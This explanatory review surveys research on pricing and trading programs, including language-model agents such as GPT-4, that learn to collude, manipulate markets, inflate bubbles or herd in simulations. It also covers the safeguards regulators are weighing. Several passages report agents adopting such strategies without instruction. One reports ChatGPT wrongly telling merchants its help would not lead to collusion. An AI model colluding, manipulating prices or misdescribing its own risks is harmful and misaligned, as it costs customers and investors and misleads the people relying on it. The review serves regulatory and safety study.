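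After the cheat was forced to cut its price slightly, from 1.78 to 1.74, it lowered the price by another 11% as soon as it regained control. This further cut makes sense if the cheat's table already reflects the coming price war, but not if the two programs were simply drifting back to their usual prices.

Collusion also mostly disappeared where theory predicts it should. Programs with no memory, which can't punish rivals, earned little more than competitive profits. With a discount factor of 0.35, too low to sustain the monopoly price, the profit gain fell to 16%. Up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the price list, which doesn't contain the exact competitive price.

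Other changes weakened collusion without eliminating it. The profit gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. It was still 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, and 70% when demand varied strongly at random. An extra seller that entered and left at random weakened collusion most. The profit gain fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and undercutting was often profitable. The researchers tested these complications only one at a time, whereas real markets have all of them at once.

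Prices can also rise when sellers take turns setting them, as two Q-learning programs do in Klein (2021), *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*. Each program responds to a price that its rival can't yet change. When they have only a few prices to choose from, the programs can learn to hold a high price. As the number of prices grows, they increasingly settle into cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one of them jumps back to a higher price. The average price in these cycles is still above the competitive level. However, taking turns may make coordination easier, because each program is briefly committed to its price.

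### Strategy or failed learning

The way a program learns can change these results. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also calculate what every other price would have earned. When the programs gave no weight to future profits, the second kind learned to price competitively, while the first kind settled on prices far above cost. The threat of retaliation could not have kept those prices high, because retaliation only reduces future profits. The programs had failed to learn that other prices would easily have earned them more.

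In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Abada and Lambin reached a similar conclusion by simulating battery operators, who profit by storing electricity and selling it later. The programs' seemingly collusive behaviour could come from poor exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. In *Collusion by mistake* (2024), they and Tchakarov found evidence that more sophisticated programs might even compete harder.

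If high prices are only mistakes, firms have a reason to correct them, and a better program would bring prices down. But if the programs punish undercutting, a better program has no reason to undercut. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied to Asker and colleagues that both happen, and called the first spurious collusion and the second genuine collusion. They traced the spurious kind to how Asker and colleagues' programs tried out prices. Each program started with far too high an estimate of every price's value, so any price it tried did worse than estimated, and it moved on to another. Because the programs never chose at random, a price that did badly early on might never be tried again.

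The researchers then ran both exploration methods in the same market, where the cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. Without memory, programs with inflated starting values settled on prices well above cost, while programs that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With a memory and a high discount factor, the random explorers earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and punished undercutting.

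This is a good answer to the claim that Q-learning programs always overprice by mistake. It is less useful for studying a real firm's software, because two programs could charge the same high price for opposite reasons, depending on a technical setting that outsiders can't see. Calvano and colleagues also acknowledge Epivent and Lambin's puzzling finding that the 2020 programs punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it.

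Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) question the forced price cut itself in *Artificial Collusion*. They simplified the market to two prices, competitive and monopoly, which leaves only 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check them all. In their simulations, about 43% of markets ended in an equilibrium where both programs punish undercutting. Another 4% ended in permanent competition, and 53% didn't reach an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the monopoly price about 75% of the time, so punishment could not explain all the high prices.

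They also constructed a pair of programs that passes the forced-cut test without being in a collusive equilibrium. If program 1 undercuts, both programs charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one, which looks like punishment. But program 1 never responds when program 2 undercuts, so program 2 could undercut in every period and earn 0.368 each time instead of 0.338.

The 2020 experiment included another check that would catch this. For each market, the researchers calculated the best response to each program's final strategy. In their main example, both programs were playing a best response in about half of the markets, with an average profit gain of 85%. At prices that high, undercutting raises immediate profit, so it can fail to be the best response only if the rival's reaction would reduce later profit by more than that gain. Roughly half of the markets therefore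 meet a strict definition of collusion. In the others, the programs were usually close to a best response, which is weaker evidence. The collusion was real, but Calvano and colleagues' claim that their programs "systematically" learn to collude is too strong.

### How long the programs take to learn

With middling values of α and β, the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle. If they changed prices every 15 minutes, as Amazon's tool can, that would take 24 years. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that at a discount factor of 0.95, profits earned after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of the total value to the firm. The programs choose more than 164 of those 165 prices at random, so the profits from collusion arrive too late to add much to that value.

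Two sellers who choose at random from this price list have a profit gain of about 50%, because most of its 15 prices are above the competitive one. If the list were centred on the competitive price, random sellers would earn over a fifth less than competitive ones. A high profit gain early in a simulation, while the algorithms are still exploring at random, is therefore very weak evidence of collusion. This doesn't affect the 70% to 90% that Calvano and colleagues reported, since they measured profits after random exploration had practically stopped.

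The figure of 165 periods also depends on a strange assumption about patience. If each period lasts 15 minutes, the firm cares about almost nothing beyond the next two days. A firm that changes prices daily and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7% would have a discount factor of 0.9999 and a horizon of about 84,500 periods. But in the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues found that the share of collusive equilibria fell to zero as the discount factor approached 1. A program with a higher discount factor has to learn much larger table values, and its exploration ends before it reaches them.

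A firm could also train its program in a simulated market before using it. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing programs that had already learned to collude with new partners. The profit gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the programs had learned applied only to their old partners. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the time the programs first took to learn. Den Boer and colleagues reply that this is still too slow for the firm to benefit, and that a firm can't learn what its customers want without selling to them. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, is more optimistic about learning what customers want, because firms can estimate demand from data and build a training market from the estimate.

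Newer learning methods may weaken the objection further. Q-learning is slow because it updates one value at a time and makes no use of the similarity in profits that neighbouring prices usually earn. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Frick in which programs that adjust their whole pricing strategy directly learned genuine collusion much faster, still without being instructed to collude. The objection about time is convincing against a Q-learning program that learns from scratch in a real shop, but much less so against pricing programs in general.

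### When one seller uses a different program

In most of these simulations, both sellers use the same learning method, start at the same moment and choose from the same prices. Den Boer and colleagues let one seller switch to Exp3, a standard method that gradually favours prices that have earned well and needs no memory of the rival's prices. With a discount factor of 0.9999, each seller's profit gain over the firm's whole horizon, including the time spent learning, was:

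| Seller's program | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A seller earns more with Exp3 whichever program its rival uses. Both would earn more if they both stayed with Q-learning, but neither has a reason to. The choice of program thus resembles the choice of price in an ordinary market, where each seller gains by undercutting. The version of *Artificial Collusion* that Management Science accepted goes further and treats the required similarity between the sellers as a sign that they would need an explicit cartel agreement.

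Calvano and colleagues agree that researchers need to test different kinds of programs against each other. Their own programs coped well with unequal costs between firms, but that doesn't show what happens when firms use different learning methods. In the simulations of other methods described earlier, two sellers with different learning programs rarely charged more than the competitive price, which supports the critics.

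But firms can end up with the same program without forming a cartel. Two shops could each subscribe to the same pricing service because it is good or cheap. They would still be unlikely to start on the same day with the same settings, and the experiment with new partners shows how much a shared history matters. The closest match to the simulated conditions would be a supplier that trained its program against copies of itself and then sold it to competing shops.

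### People and programs in the same market

People also collude in laboratory markets, so a high price between two programs doesn't show that replacing people with programs raises prices. Werner tested whether it does by putting students and Q-learning programs in the same simple market. In each round, 60 simulated customers buy from the cheapest seller and will pay up to 4. Sellers have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. After each round there is a 95% chance of another, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.95.

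For the markets with people, Werner trained many programs against each other and selected one that was profitable and hard to exploit. It no longer learned during the experiment. It charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charged 1. Suppose a person and the program are both charging 4, so each earns 120 per round. If the person drops to 3, she wins all the customers and earns 180. The program then charges 1, and the most she can earn is 30, by also charging 1. Her total for the two rounds is 210, instead of the 240 she would have earned by staying at 4. Since both charged 1, the program returns to 4 in the next round.

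The average market prices were:

| Who sets the prices | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One program, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two programs and one person | – | 2.48 |
| Programs only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

Two programs came close to a perfect cartel, but one program facing one person did no better than two people. With three sellers, programs had an advantage only over beginners. People who played three games against different opponents raised their average price from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the last, about the same price as three programs reached.

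The price of 1.32 with one program and two people is the most surprising result. The program's strictness may explain it. If both people settle on 3, the program charges 1 in every round and takes all the customers. To end this pattern, all three sellers must charge 1 in the same round, and both people must then go straight to 4 along with the program. However, the difference from the all-human markets is only weakly significant, because there were just seven independent groups of each kind.

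A more forgiving program can have the opposite effect. Werner describes an experiment by Normann and Sternberg in which one of three sellers was a tit-for-tat program, which answers cooperation with cooperation and undercutting with undercutting. Prices were higher than in markets with three people. Whether participants knew that they were playing against a program made no difference, which suggests that they were responding to its behaviour rather than to the idea of a machine. Normann and Sternberg wrote their program's rule, while Werner's program learned its own, so the two experiments don't show whether learning itself raises or lowers prices in mixed markets.

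*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) analyzes mixed markets mathematically. In its model, N sellers have no costs, the cheapest seller wins all the customers, and the highest possible price is 1. At first every seller uses an AI agent, and the agents' strategies are in an equilibrium where the price may be as high as 1. Then one seller starts setting prices by hand. The model treats this person as a no-regret learner, like the first seller in the example of collusion without threats.

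If that seller was earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most (ln N + 1)/N, whatever threats the agents make against each other. The limit is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred. Prices fall because a no-regret learner always captures a substantial share of the market's total profit, no matter how many rivals there are. While everyone uses an agent, a typical seller among ten earns only about a tenth of the total. If prices stayed high after she took over, she would earn much more than before, so she would already have had a reason to switch, and the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

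If several people take over, the price falls faster. With M people, it is at most M/e^(M−1), so with five it is at most 0.09, even in a market with many AI sellers. The limits are weak in small markets. With one person among two sellers, the limit is 0.85, which fits the earlier finding by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that a no-regret learner and a seller with random prices can keep prices high. With one person among three sellers, the limit is 0.70. The price in Werner's market of one person and two programs was 62% of the maximum, which happens to be below that limit.

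The result also depends on the AI agents keeping their old strategies. Collina and colleagues show that if the agents can recognise which sellers have switched to people and adapt to them, prices can stay high however many sellers there are. Real people may also not behave like no-regret learners. Two of Werner's students could learn to collude with each other, but a seller who only looks for the best single price would not try to.

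### How common such programs are

Even critics such as Den Boer and colleagues think that someone could certainly build a program that performs well and learns to collude, but they don't think Q-learning is such a program. Simulations show that a program can learn to punish undercutting without being told to, but they can't establish how many firms use such programs or whether those firms' closest rivals do too.

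There is some evidence that learning programs are in use. Werner cites a paper by researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, describing a pricing program that uses a form of Q-learning and outperformed the company's earlier methods. He also cites a survey by Calzolari and Hanspach of pricing tools for sellers on marketplaces like Amazon. Suppliers described 27% of the tools as learning by themselves and 44% as using simpler methods such as fixed rules, but a supplier may advertise a tool as learning when it does little more than forecast demand. The survey also doesn't show how many sellers use each tool, or how often two sellers with learning tools compete in the same market.

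## Simulated financial markets with learning agents

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In April 2025, it warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that more autonomous trading programs might find weaknesses in other firms' strategies and exploit them in ways that trigger or amplify price movements. The programs might also learn that market stress gives them more chances to profit, and then act to make stress more likely.

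The Committee presented this only as a possibility. At the time, firms were still experimenting with autonomous trading strategies, and many markets had too little good data to train them. Outsiders also can't tell which traders in a real market use which programs. Researchers have therefore tested the idea mainly in simulated markets.

### Informed traders who hold back

A trader who buys on private information loses part of her advantage, because her buying moves the price towards the true value. Suppose a share trades at 100 and two speculators know it is worth 112. Every share they buy raises the price by 0.1, and they pay the final price for all their shares.

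| What the speculators do | Units each buys | Price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maximises its own profit | 40 | 108 | 160 |
| They act as a cartel | 30 | 106 | 180 |
| One cheats on the cartel | 45 (cheat), 30 (other) | 107.5 | 202.5 (cheat), 135 (other) |

The cartel buys less and earns more. It also makes the price less accurate, since the price rises only halfway to the true value instead of two thirds of the way.

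*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) extended economist Albert Kyle's standard 1985 model of informed trading to test whether programs would learn this restraint. In each period the asset takes a new value, which only a few speculators know. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value. Another group of investors ignores news about the value and buys more when the price is low. A market maker takes the other side of the remaining orders and sets the price to limit its inventory costs and pricing errors.

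The researchers then replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs that could not communicate and remembered only the previous period's price and asset value. In both calm and very noisy markets, the programs learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, and earned profits above the competitive level. In a later talk, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) added that this did not happen at moderate levels of noise. This is because calm and noisy markets produce restraint in different ways.

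In calm markets, the programs punish aggressive trading. They hold back until the price moves suspiciously far, then all trade hard for a while, which lowers everyone's profits. In the example, cheating moves the price from 106 to 107.5. Suppose the programs punish any price above 107, and noise traders typically move the price by 0.5 (one standard deviation). The programs then punish cheating 84% of the time, and they punish 2% of the time when nobody has cheated. If noise traders typically move the price by 5, those figures become 54% and 42%, so the threat of punishment hardly deters anyone.

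Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational speculators can't sustain collusion through such punishments when noise is high or when prices stay very close to what the public information justifies. To collude this way, speculators must be able to learn enough about each other's trades from prices, and to trade without moving the price so much that their private information loses its value.

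In noisy markets, the programs trade too little because they learn badly. Suppose a program correctly estimates that buying 45 units earns 202.5 and buying 30 earns 180. It buys 45, but noise traders push the price up by another 6, so it loses 67.5. If each result counts for a tenth of the new estimate, its estimate for 45 units falls to 175.5. The program now prefers to buy 30, and unless it tries 45 again at random, it will never discover its mistake. A lucky result does less lasting damage, because the program keeps making the same trade and its estimate moves back towards the correct value. When the noise has a standard deviation of 5, bad luck this severe occurs in about one trade in nine.

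Larger trades have more variable results, so the programs are more likely to abandon them. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", but it is profitable in the long run when every program does it (Goldstein, quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Changing the programs' settings separates the two explanations. In calm markets, where the threat of future punishment sustained collusion, more patient programs colluded more. Patience made little difference in noisy markets, but profits there rose when the programs forgot old results faster. Calvano and colleagues made a similar distinction between genuine and spurious collusion in shops. Both calm and noisy markets became less liquid, meaning that people could trade less without moving the price, and prices reflected less of what the speculators knew. The profits came mainly from investors who ignored the news when markets were calm, and from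 noise traders when they were noisy.

### How far these results reach

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas according to the paper's abstract there is no agreement, communication or intent. For calm markets this is mostly a dispute about a word, because the programs' behavior there fits the usual meaning of tacit collusion. The objection is stronger for noisy markets, where the result is a market failure but not strategic exploitation. The programs there don't deter one another from anything. Each has misjudged its own best trade, and a better program could take their profits by trading more.

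All the programs in these simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings. Similar programs seem more likely to spread because firms buy from the same few suppliers, as Dou and colleagues suggest, than because firms avoid upgrading. Dou and colleagues also argue that firms might keep using similar basic programs, because an upgrade by one would push the others to upgrade until none earned much. The firms would then be better off as a group if nobody upgraded, but each would still gain by upgrading first, just as den Boer and colleagues' sellers gained by switching programs.

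Goldstein thinks the results should carry over to real markets because programs, unlike people in a laboratory, can't tell an experiment from the real thing. That removes one reason for doubt, but the most important doubt is whether the simulated market resembles a real one. The objection that Q-learning would take too long in a real shop also applies to trading. The 2025 paper describes the work more cautiously, as qualitative and a proof of concept.

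More advanced programs, which use neural networks instead of tables of values, have shown similar restraint in another task. Lillo and Macrì simulated two such programs that each had to sell a large holding of the same asset, where every sale lowers the price for both. The programs lost less to falling prices than theory predicts for competing sellers. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) tested whether punishment could explain this. When one program departed from the selling pattern the pair had learned, the other responded in ways that punished it. This makes it less likely that the programs had failed to learn, although den Boer and colleagues showed that a pair of programs can pass such a test without being in a collusive equilibrium.

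Learning programs sometimes harm each other. In *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025), many AI traders learning at once disrupted one another, which reduced their profits and made the market less efficient and less liquid. Other investors can therefore face a worse market even when the programs don't benefit.

### Building a bubble and selling it

Restraint makes prices less accurate, but it doesn't cause the stress the Committee had in mind. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a second project by the same three researchers, comes closer to simulating it. The speculators are learning programs with an added planning module that helps them anticipate how today's trades will change the market later. The market also includes trend-followers, and arbitrageurs who want to correct wrong prices but can trade only limited amounts.

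The speculators could profit from the strategy that De Long and colleagues described, buying to attract trend-followers and then selling to them, but several speculators would struggle to carry it out without an agreement. In the earlier example, the purchase of 100 units and the trend-followers' reaction lift the price from 100 to 102. Suppose two speculators each buy 50 of those units. If they sell at the same pace, each makes a profit of 50. If one sells first, she makes 62.5 and the other makes 37.5. Each therefore wants to sell just before the other, and a speculator who expects this may not join in at all. Punishing someone who sells early is also difficult, because the others have little to punish her with if no large bubble forms.

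The planning programs overcame both problems without communicating, by learning a more elaborate version of the punishment strategy from calm markets. When trend-following was strong, they created bubbles and coordinated their selling. They also learned the reverse, pushing prices too low and then buying. In a typical case Goldstein describes, good news raises the asset's value, the programs drive the price well above the new value, and the price falls back as they sell. Programs without the planning module did not produce this pattern. In the slides for the talk, Goldstein (2026) calls the reversal crash-like.

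Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) brought this work to a wider audience in October. It supports the first half of the Committee's warning well, because the programs found a weakness in other traders' strategies and exploited it by amplifying price movements. Their profit depended entirely on how the trend-followers reacted.

The other half of the warning, that programs might try to bring about market stress, goes further than this evidence. A bubble in one asset is much smaller than the crises that worry the Committee, in which heavily indebted firms have to sell at the same time. The simulated programs also need traders they can keep exploiting. Trend-followers who lose money in every bubble may eventually stop following trends, and arbitrageurs with more capital would sell before the bubble grew large. The strategy would work best in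 markets where new trend-followers keep arriving and few people can bet against them.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

A program can also learn to manipulate a market without partners. The researcher Takanobu Mizuta reported an early case in 2020. He built a trading program with a genetic algorithm, which starts with many strategies, keeps the most profitable, and combines and alters them to produce new ones. After training in a simulated market, the program settled on manipulation as its best strategy, although Mizuta had not intended this. He suggested that regulators might have to make developers responsible for preventing such manipulation.

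According to the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Michael Wellman similarly worries that a program might start by exploiting price differences between markets, which is legal and useful, and then learn to create those differences with misleading orders.

A program can learn to manipulate a market only if it can see how prices respond to its own trades. Suppose a firm trains a program on last year's prices. If the program "buys" 10,000 shares at noon, the purchase doesn't change the recorded price at 12:01, so the program can't learn that large purchases attract other buyers. It could learn this in a simulator where prices react to its trades, or by trading with real money. A regulator who wants to know whether a program might manipulate a market could therefore begin by asking how the firm trained it.

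This limitation applies to a recent simulation of automated cryptocurrency markets, where a formula rather than a human dealer sets the price. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of trading program on almost two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. Each program could hold nothing, invest half its money or invest all of it. The "rational" program earned rewards for profit and penalties for risk and frequent trading. The "herd-follower" earned extra for following recent price trends, and the "manipulator" earned extra for trading a lot.

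The herd-followers had the most frequent bad spells, defined by hourly losses of more than 2%, but these ended quickly. The manipulators had the fewest, but theirs lasted longest. Aldridge and colleagues suggest that regulators should target particular kinds of behaviour instead of putting the same limits on everyone.

The experiment gives little support for that advice. The programs traded at recorded prices that they couldn't affect, and each trained alone, so the results measure the programs' own losses, not stress in the market. The manipulator traded a lot because the researchers rewarded it for trading, so its behavior doesn't show that it discovered manipulation. For two of the three currencies, one version of the rational program learned to hold nothing. Aldridge and colleagues treat the pilot as a source of hypotheses, which they plan to test on data from the US stock market.

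### Herding without a strategy

The Committee also worried that programs built on similar models and data would take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. Such herding can do great damage. Kohli (2026) notes in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* that before the crash of October 1987, institutions managed $60–90 billion of shares with formulas that sold as prices fell.

Learning programs can pick up trading habits from the markets in which they train. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train simulated traders, some in markets with bubbles and some in markets without. Traders with no experience of bubbles learned to follow short-term trends, which made later bubbles worse. Those with experience paid more attention to what the asset was worth and tended to dampen bubbles. Firms could therefore train programs on past crises,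 but the Bank of England notes that AI may struggle most with unprecedented shocks.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses work by Hansen and Lee, who repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of people. The models mostly relied on their own information rather than following the crowd. When told to maximise profit, they began to copy earlier traders when copying was profitable, though they still missed most of those opportunities, and they also copied more often when it was unprofitable. A firm would probably tell its trading agent to maximise profit, so the finding that models mostly rely on their own information may not apply to agents in use.

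Kohli built a larger simulation of AI-managed savings. Millions of people might soon ask an AI agent to invest for them, and most of those agents would run on a few companies' models. Kohli first calculates how independent the agents' opinions would be. Two clients' agents have views with a correlation of

(1 − h) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × H],

where h is the part of a view that reflects the client's own circumstances, ρ is the part of the models' opinions that all providers share, and H is the chance that two clients use the same provider. With Kohli's estimates of 0.4, 0.48 and 0.66, the correlation is 0.49. Dividing 1 by this figure gives the number of independent investors that would behave like the whole group, which is about two, however many clients there are. Even if every client used a different provider, the group would behave like only three and a half investors. *Why Better Models Can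 Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which simulated language-model traders in a market with one asset, likewise predicts that adding more traders would not remove their shared risk.

To test whether these shared opinions would cause crashes, Kohli simulated 20 shares using returns from 1990 to 2022. Each agent checks its client's risk every day and trades at once if necessary. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve them after the client has lost 15%. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price movements. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trades pushed the market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

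These falls were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those from an older kind of automated adviser, which used the same opinions but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on different days for different clients. These ratios are uncertain. At a 5% market share, the estimate was 1.82 ± 0.79, based on only three simulated economies.

Shared opinions mattered much less than shared selling rules. If every agent prefers banks to airlines, money moves from one to the other and the market as a whole barely changes, but if every agent sells when volatility rises, prices fall across the market. Spreading clients across more providers therefore did not reduce market-wide selling, though it did limit the damage when a single provider's model went wrong. False bad news that reached only one provider lowered the market by 1.05% when that provider had 80% of clients, and by 0.19% when it had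 10%.

Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10% of the market:

| Crisis | Fall without agents | Change caused by agents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | 2.5 deeper |
| 2008 | 67.8% | 1.5 shallower |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 8.6 deeper |
| 2022 | 17.8% | 0.2 shallower |

The agents did the most harm in the sudden crash of 2020. In the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, they sold early and began buying again before the market reached its lowest point. This made losses come earlier but did not make the final fall deeper.

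Kohli gave these agents random opinions with a chosen degree of similarity and wrote their selling rules by hand. The finding that selling rules drive crashes therefore depends partly on the decision to give so many agents such rules. The agents also do not learn and are not language models, so the simulation does not show how a real language-model agent would respond when its client's savings fall by 15%.

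A joint project of central banks may help to answer that. In Project Logos, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are observing language-model agents in a simulated financial market. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said the partners want to find out which features of an agent's design could cause herding (Breeden, 2026). Kohli's results suggest varying the agents' risk limits separately from their underlying models, since researchers who changed both together might blame the models for a problem caused by the limits.

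### Safeguards that central banks are considering

Opinion at the Bank of England had been moving this way for some time. In 2024 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Committee, suggested that a market full of autonomous trading programs might absorb new information better than one run by people, but withstand shocks less well. By June 2026 Breeden thought trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She doubted people could realistically approve every action an agent takes. Regulators would therefore have to ask both whether each firm uses its models competently and whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do.

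One safeguard she raised is a market-wide limit or stop on trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, similar to today's circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall. This would give people time to intervene, but it may not be enough against herding. Kohli's simulation includes a circuit breaker that stops agents from pushing the market down further once it has fallen 7% in a day, and the agents still made the 2020 crash much deeper. A daily limit lets them start selling again the next morning. A circuit breaker also wouldn't stop informed programs from holding back, because their restraint never causes a sudden fall.

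Kohli found that changing the agents' automation worked better. Giving them different risk limits, spreading their trades over several days and capping their share of trading cut the worst market falls by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Supervisors could also watch for trouble without seeing anyone's portfolio, using an index that combined the agents' total trading with public prices. Across simulated economies, this index explained 56% of the variation in later selling, while the concentration of providers explained none.

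Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public goals, such as keeping markets stable. For example, a designer could reduce a program's reward whenever its trades amplify a price movement. But a firm that did this alone would lose profits to its rivals, so regulators would probably have to require it of every firm.

Choosing the right penalty would also be difficult. Aldridge and colleagues' reward formula includes a penalty for holding an asset during a crash. This is prudent for a single small trader, but if thousands of large programs had the same penalty, each would have a reason to sell as soon as a crash began, and together they would make the crash worse. A penalty for moving the price would avoid that problem, but it could also discourage informed traders from correcting a wrong price.

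Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use a game-theoretic model to predict that AI will make financial crises faster and more severe, and that the likelihood of a crisis will depend on how well the authorities engage with AI. They recommend that the authorities prepare to act at the speed of the market by building their own AI systems, connecting them directly to those of financial firms, and setting up emergency lending and similar support that starts automatically. But a program that can learn how others react could discover what triggers this support and trade ahead of it.

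Goldstein would change the legal test for misconduct. Regulators usually look for communication or intent before they act against collusion, and his simulated programs colluded without either. Regulators could catch such programs by judging only the results, but they could also punish a firm whose program had merely become too cautious after a few bad trades. They could tell collusion from excess caution by running a firm's program in a simulated market, forcing a rival to trade aggressively, and checking whether the program retaliates.

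## Experiments with language-model agents in markets

Language-model agents need no long training in the market, but the prices they set depend partly on how their owners word the instructions.

### Two sellers run by GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language-model agents in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. The competitive price in that market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. In the original experiments, from December 2023 and January 2024, both sellers used GPT-4, the model that had done best in a trial with a single seller.

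In each period, the agent received its cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It wrote new notes and then set a price. The researchers did not tell it how demand worked or that its rival was a program, and the agents could not exchange messages. Each market ran for 300 periods.

The researchers compared two prompts, or sets of written instructions. In both, they told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. In the first, they added only that the agent should avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the second, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options to gather data, and pointed out that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more.

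Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level across 21 markets each. With the second prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The first prompt led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above 1.93, and profits close to a monopolist's. Only the second prompt mentioned that lower prices sell more, but that did not cause the difference. Agents with the first prompt consistently gave the right answer when the researchers asked them about it.

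If a shop changed its prices every 15 minutes, 300 periods would take about three days, while Q-learning programs would need 24 years. The objection that collusion would take too long to learn is therefore weak for language models.

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first prompt, and reported the results in the latest revision of their paper. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit was about 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, so the newer model still overcharged, but less profitably than GPT-4 had.

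They also paired a GPT-4 seller using the first prompt with one using the second. The seller with the second prompt charged less and earned more, so an owner facing a rival using the first would prefer the second. Yet both owners would earn more if they both used the first prompt than if they both used the second. If both chose the second, customers would still pay about 1.69.

### Fear of a price war

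Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans to find out why the agents kept prices high. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. Nearly all of those were about avoiding one, and about 60% came from agents with the first prompt.

The researchers then tested whether such sentences affected prices. They reset a market to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 0.039 on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Inserting sentences about undercutting instead lowered it by 0.038, so erasing the notes can't explain both changes.

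The price-war sentences had a larger effect on agents with the second prompt (0.058) than on those with the first (0.020). This fits the idea that agents with the first prompt were already avoiding price wars. The experiment is good evidence that concern about price wars raises prices, but the effect is small and the trials covered only periods 2 to 13. Most of the overcharging may have other causes.

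Their evidence that the agents punish undercutting is weaker. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, an agent with the first prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next period. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) point out that a seller who cares only about today's profit also lowers its price when a rival does, because its most profitable price has fallen. They ran the same analysis on an agent told to maximise only current profit and found a similar pattern.

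Instructions can also have unexpected effects. Fish and colleagues added a line to the second prompt saying that profit now is always better than profit later. In theory, this should weaken collusion, but the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. The researchers speculate that discussing the future, even to play it down, made the model give it more attention.

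A merchant could not discover the risk of collusion by asking the model. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set their prices would lead them to collude, its answer was no.

Roya News' *AI systems acting as agents successfully complete real financial transactions among themselves* describes an Anthropic trial in which agents made 186 deals with each other. The agents' initial instructions had little or no effect on the likelihood of a sale. More advanced models got better deals, though participants did not clearly notice.

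### Producing less and dividing the market

Firms can also collude by limiting output. In the earlier example, two firms each make 4 units and earn a profit of 16. If both cut back to 3 units, the price would rise from 16 to 18, and each firm would earn a profit of 18.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tested agents in a market of this kind, where they chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. The agents could see past results but did not know the formulas behind them. They made close to the best decisions against simple programs that played competitively, but against each other they produced too little, and the price rose to as much as twice the competitive level.

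Deshpande and Jacobson argue that this was collusion rather than incompetence, because the same agents invested nearly the right amount and responded well to competitive rivals. In markets with firms of different sizes, the small firms produced roughly the competitive amount or more, while the larger ones produced less. The argument is reasonable but indirect. A more direct test would be to force one firm to expand and see whether the others retaliated.

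The researchers also found a possible remedy, which was to make the few largest firms choose whatever output would maximise immediate profit. The price then returned to the competitive level, even though language models still ran the other firms. A large firm that follows this rule produces more whenever the price is high, so the others gain little by restricting their own output. To enforce this rule, a regulator would need to know a lot about each firm's costs and customers.

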